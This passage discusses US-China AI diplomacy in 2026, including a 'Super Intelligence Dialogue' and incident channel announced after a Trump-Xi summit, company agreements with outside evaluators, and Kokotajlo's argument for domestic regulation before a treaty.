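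On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The dialogue could lead to negotiations about chips or research, but it does not limit either. Four days after the announcement, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

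The practical steps since then have come from companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made agreements with outside evaluators, but these give a rival government nothing it could check.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. Domestic rules would also show whether regulators can slow algorithmic progress while companies keep buying chips, before a treaty depends on their ability to do so.
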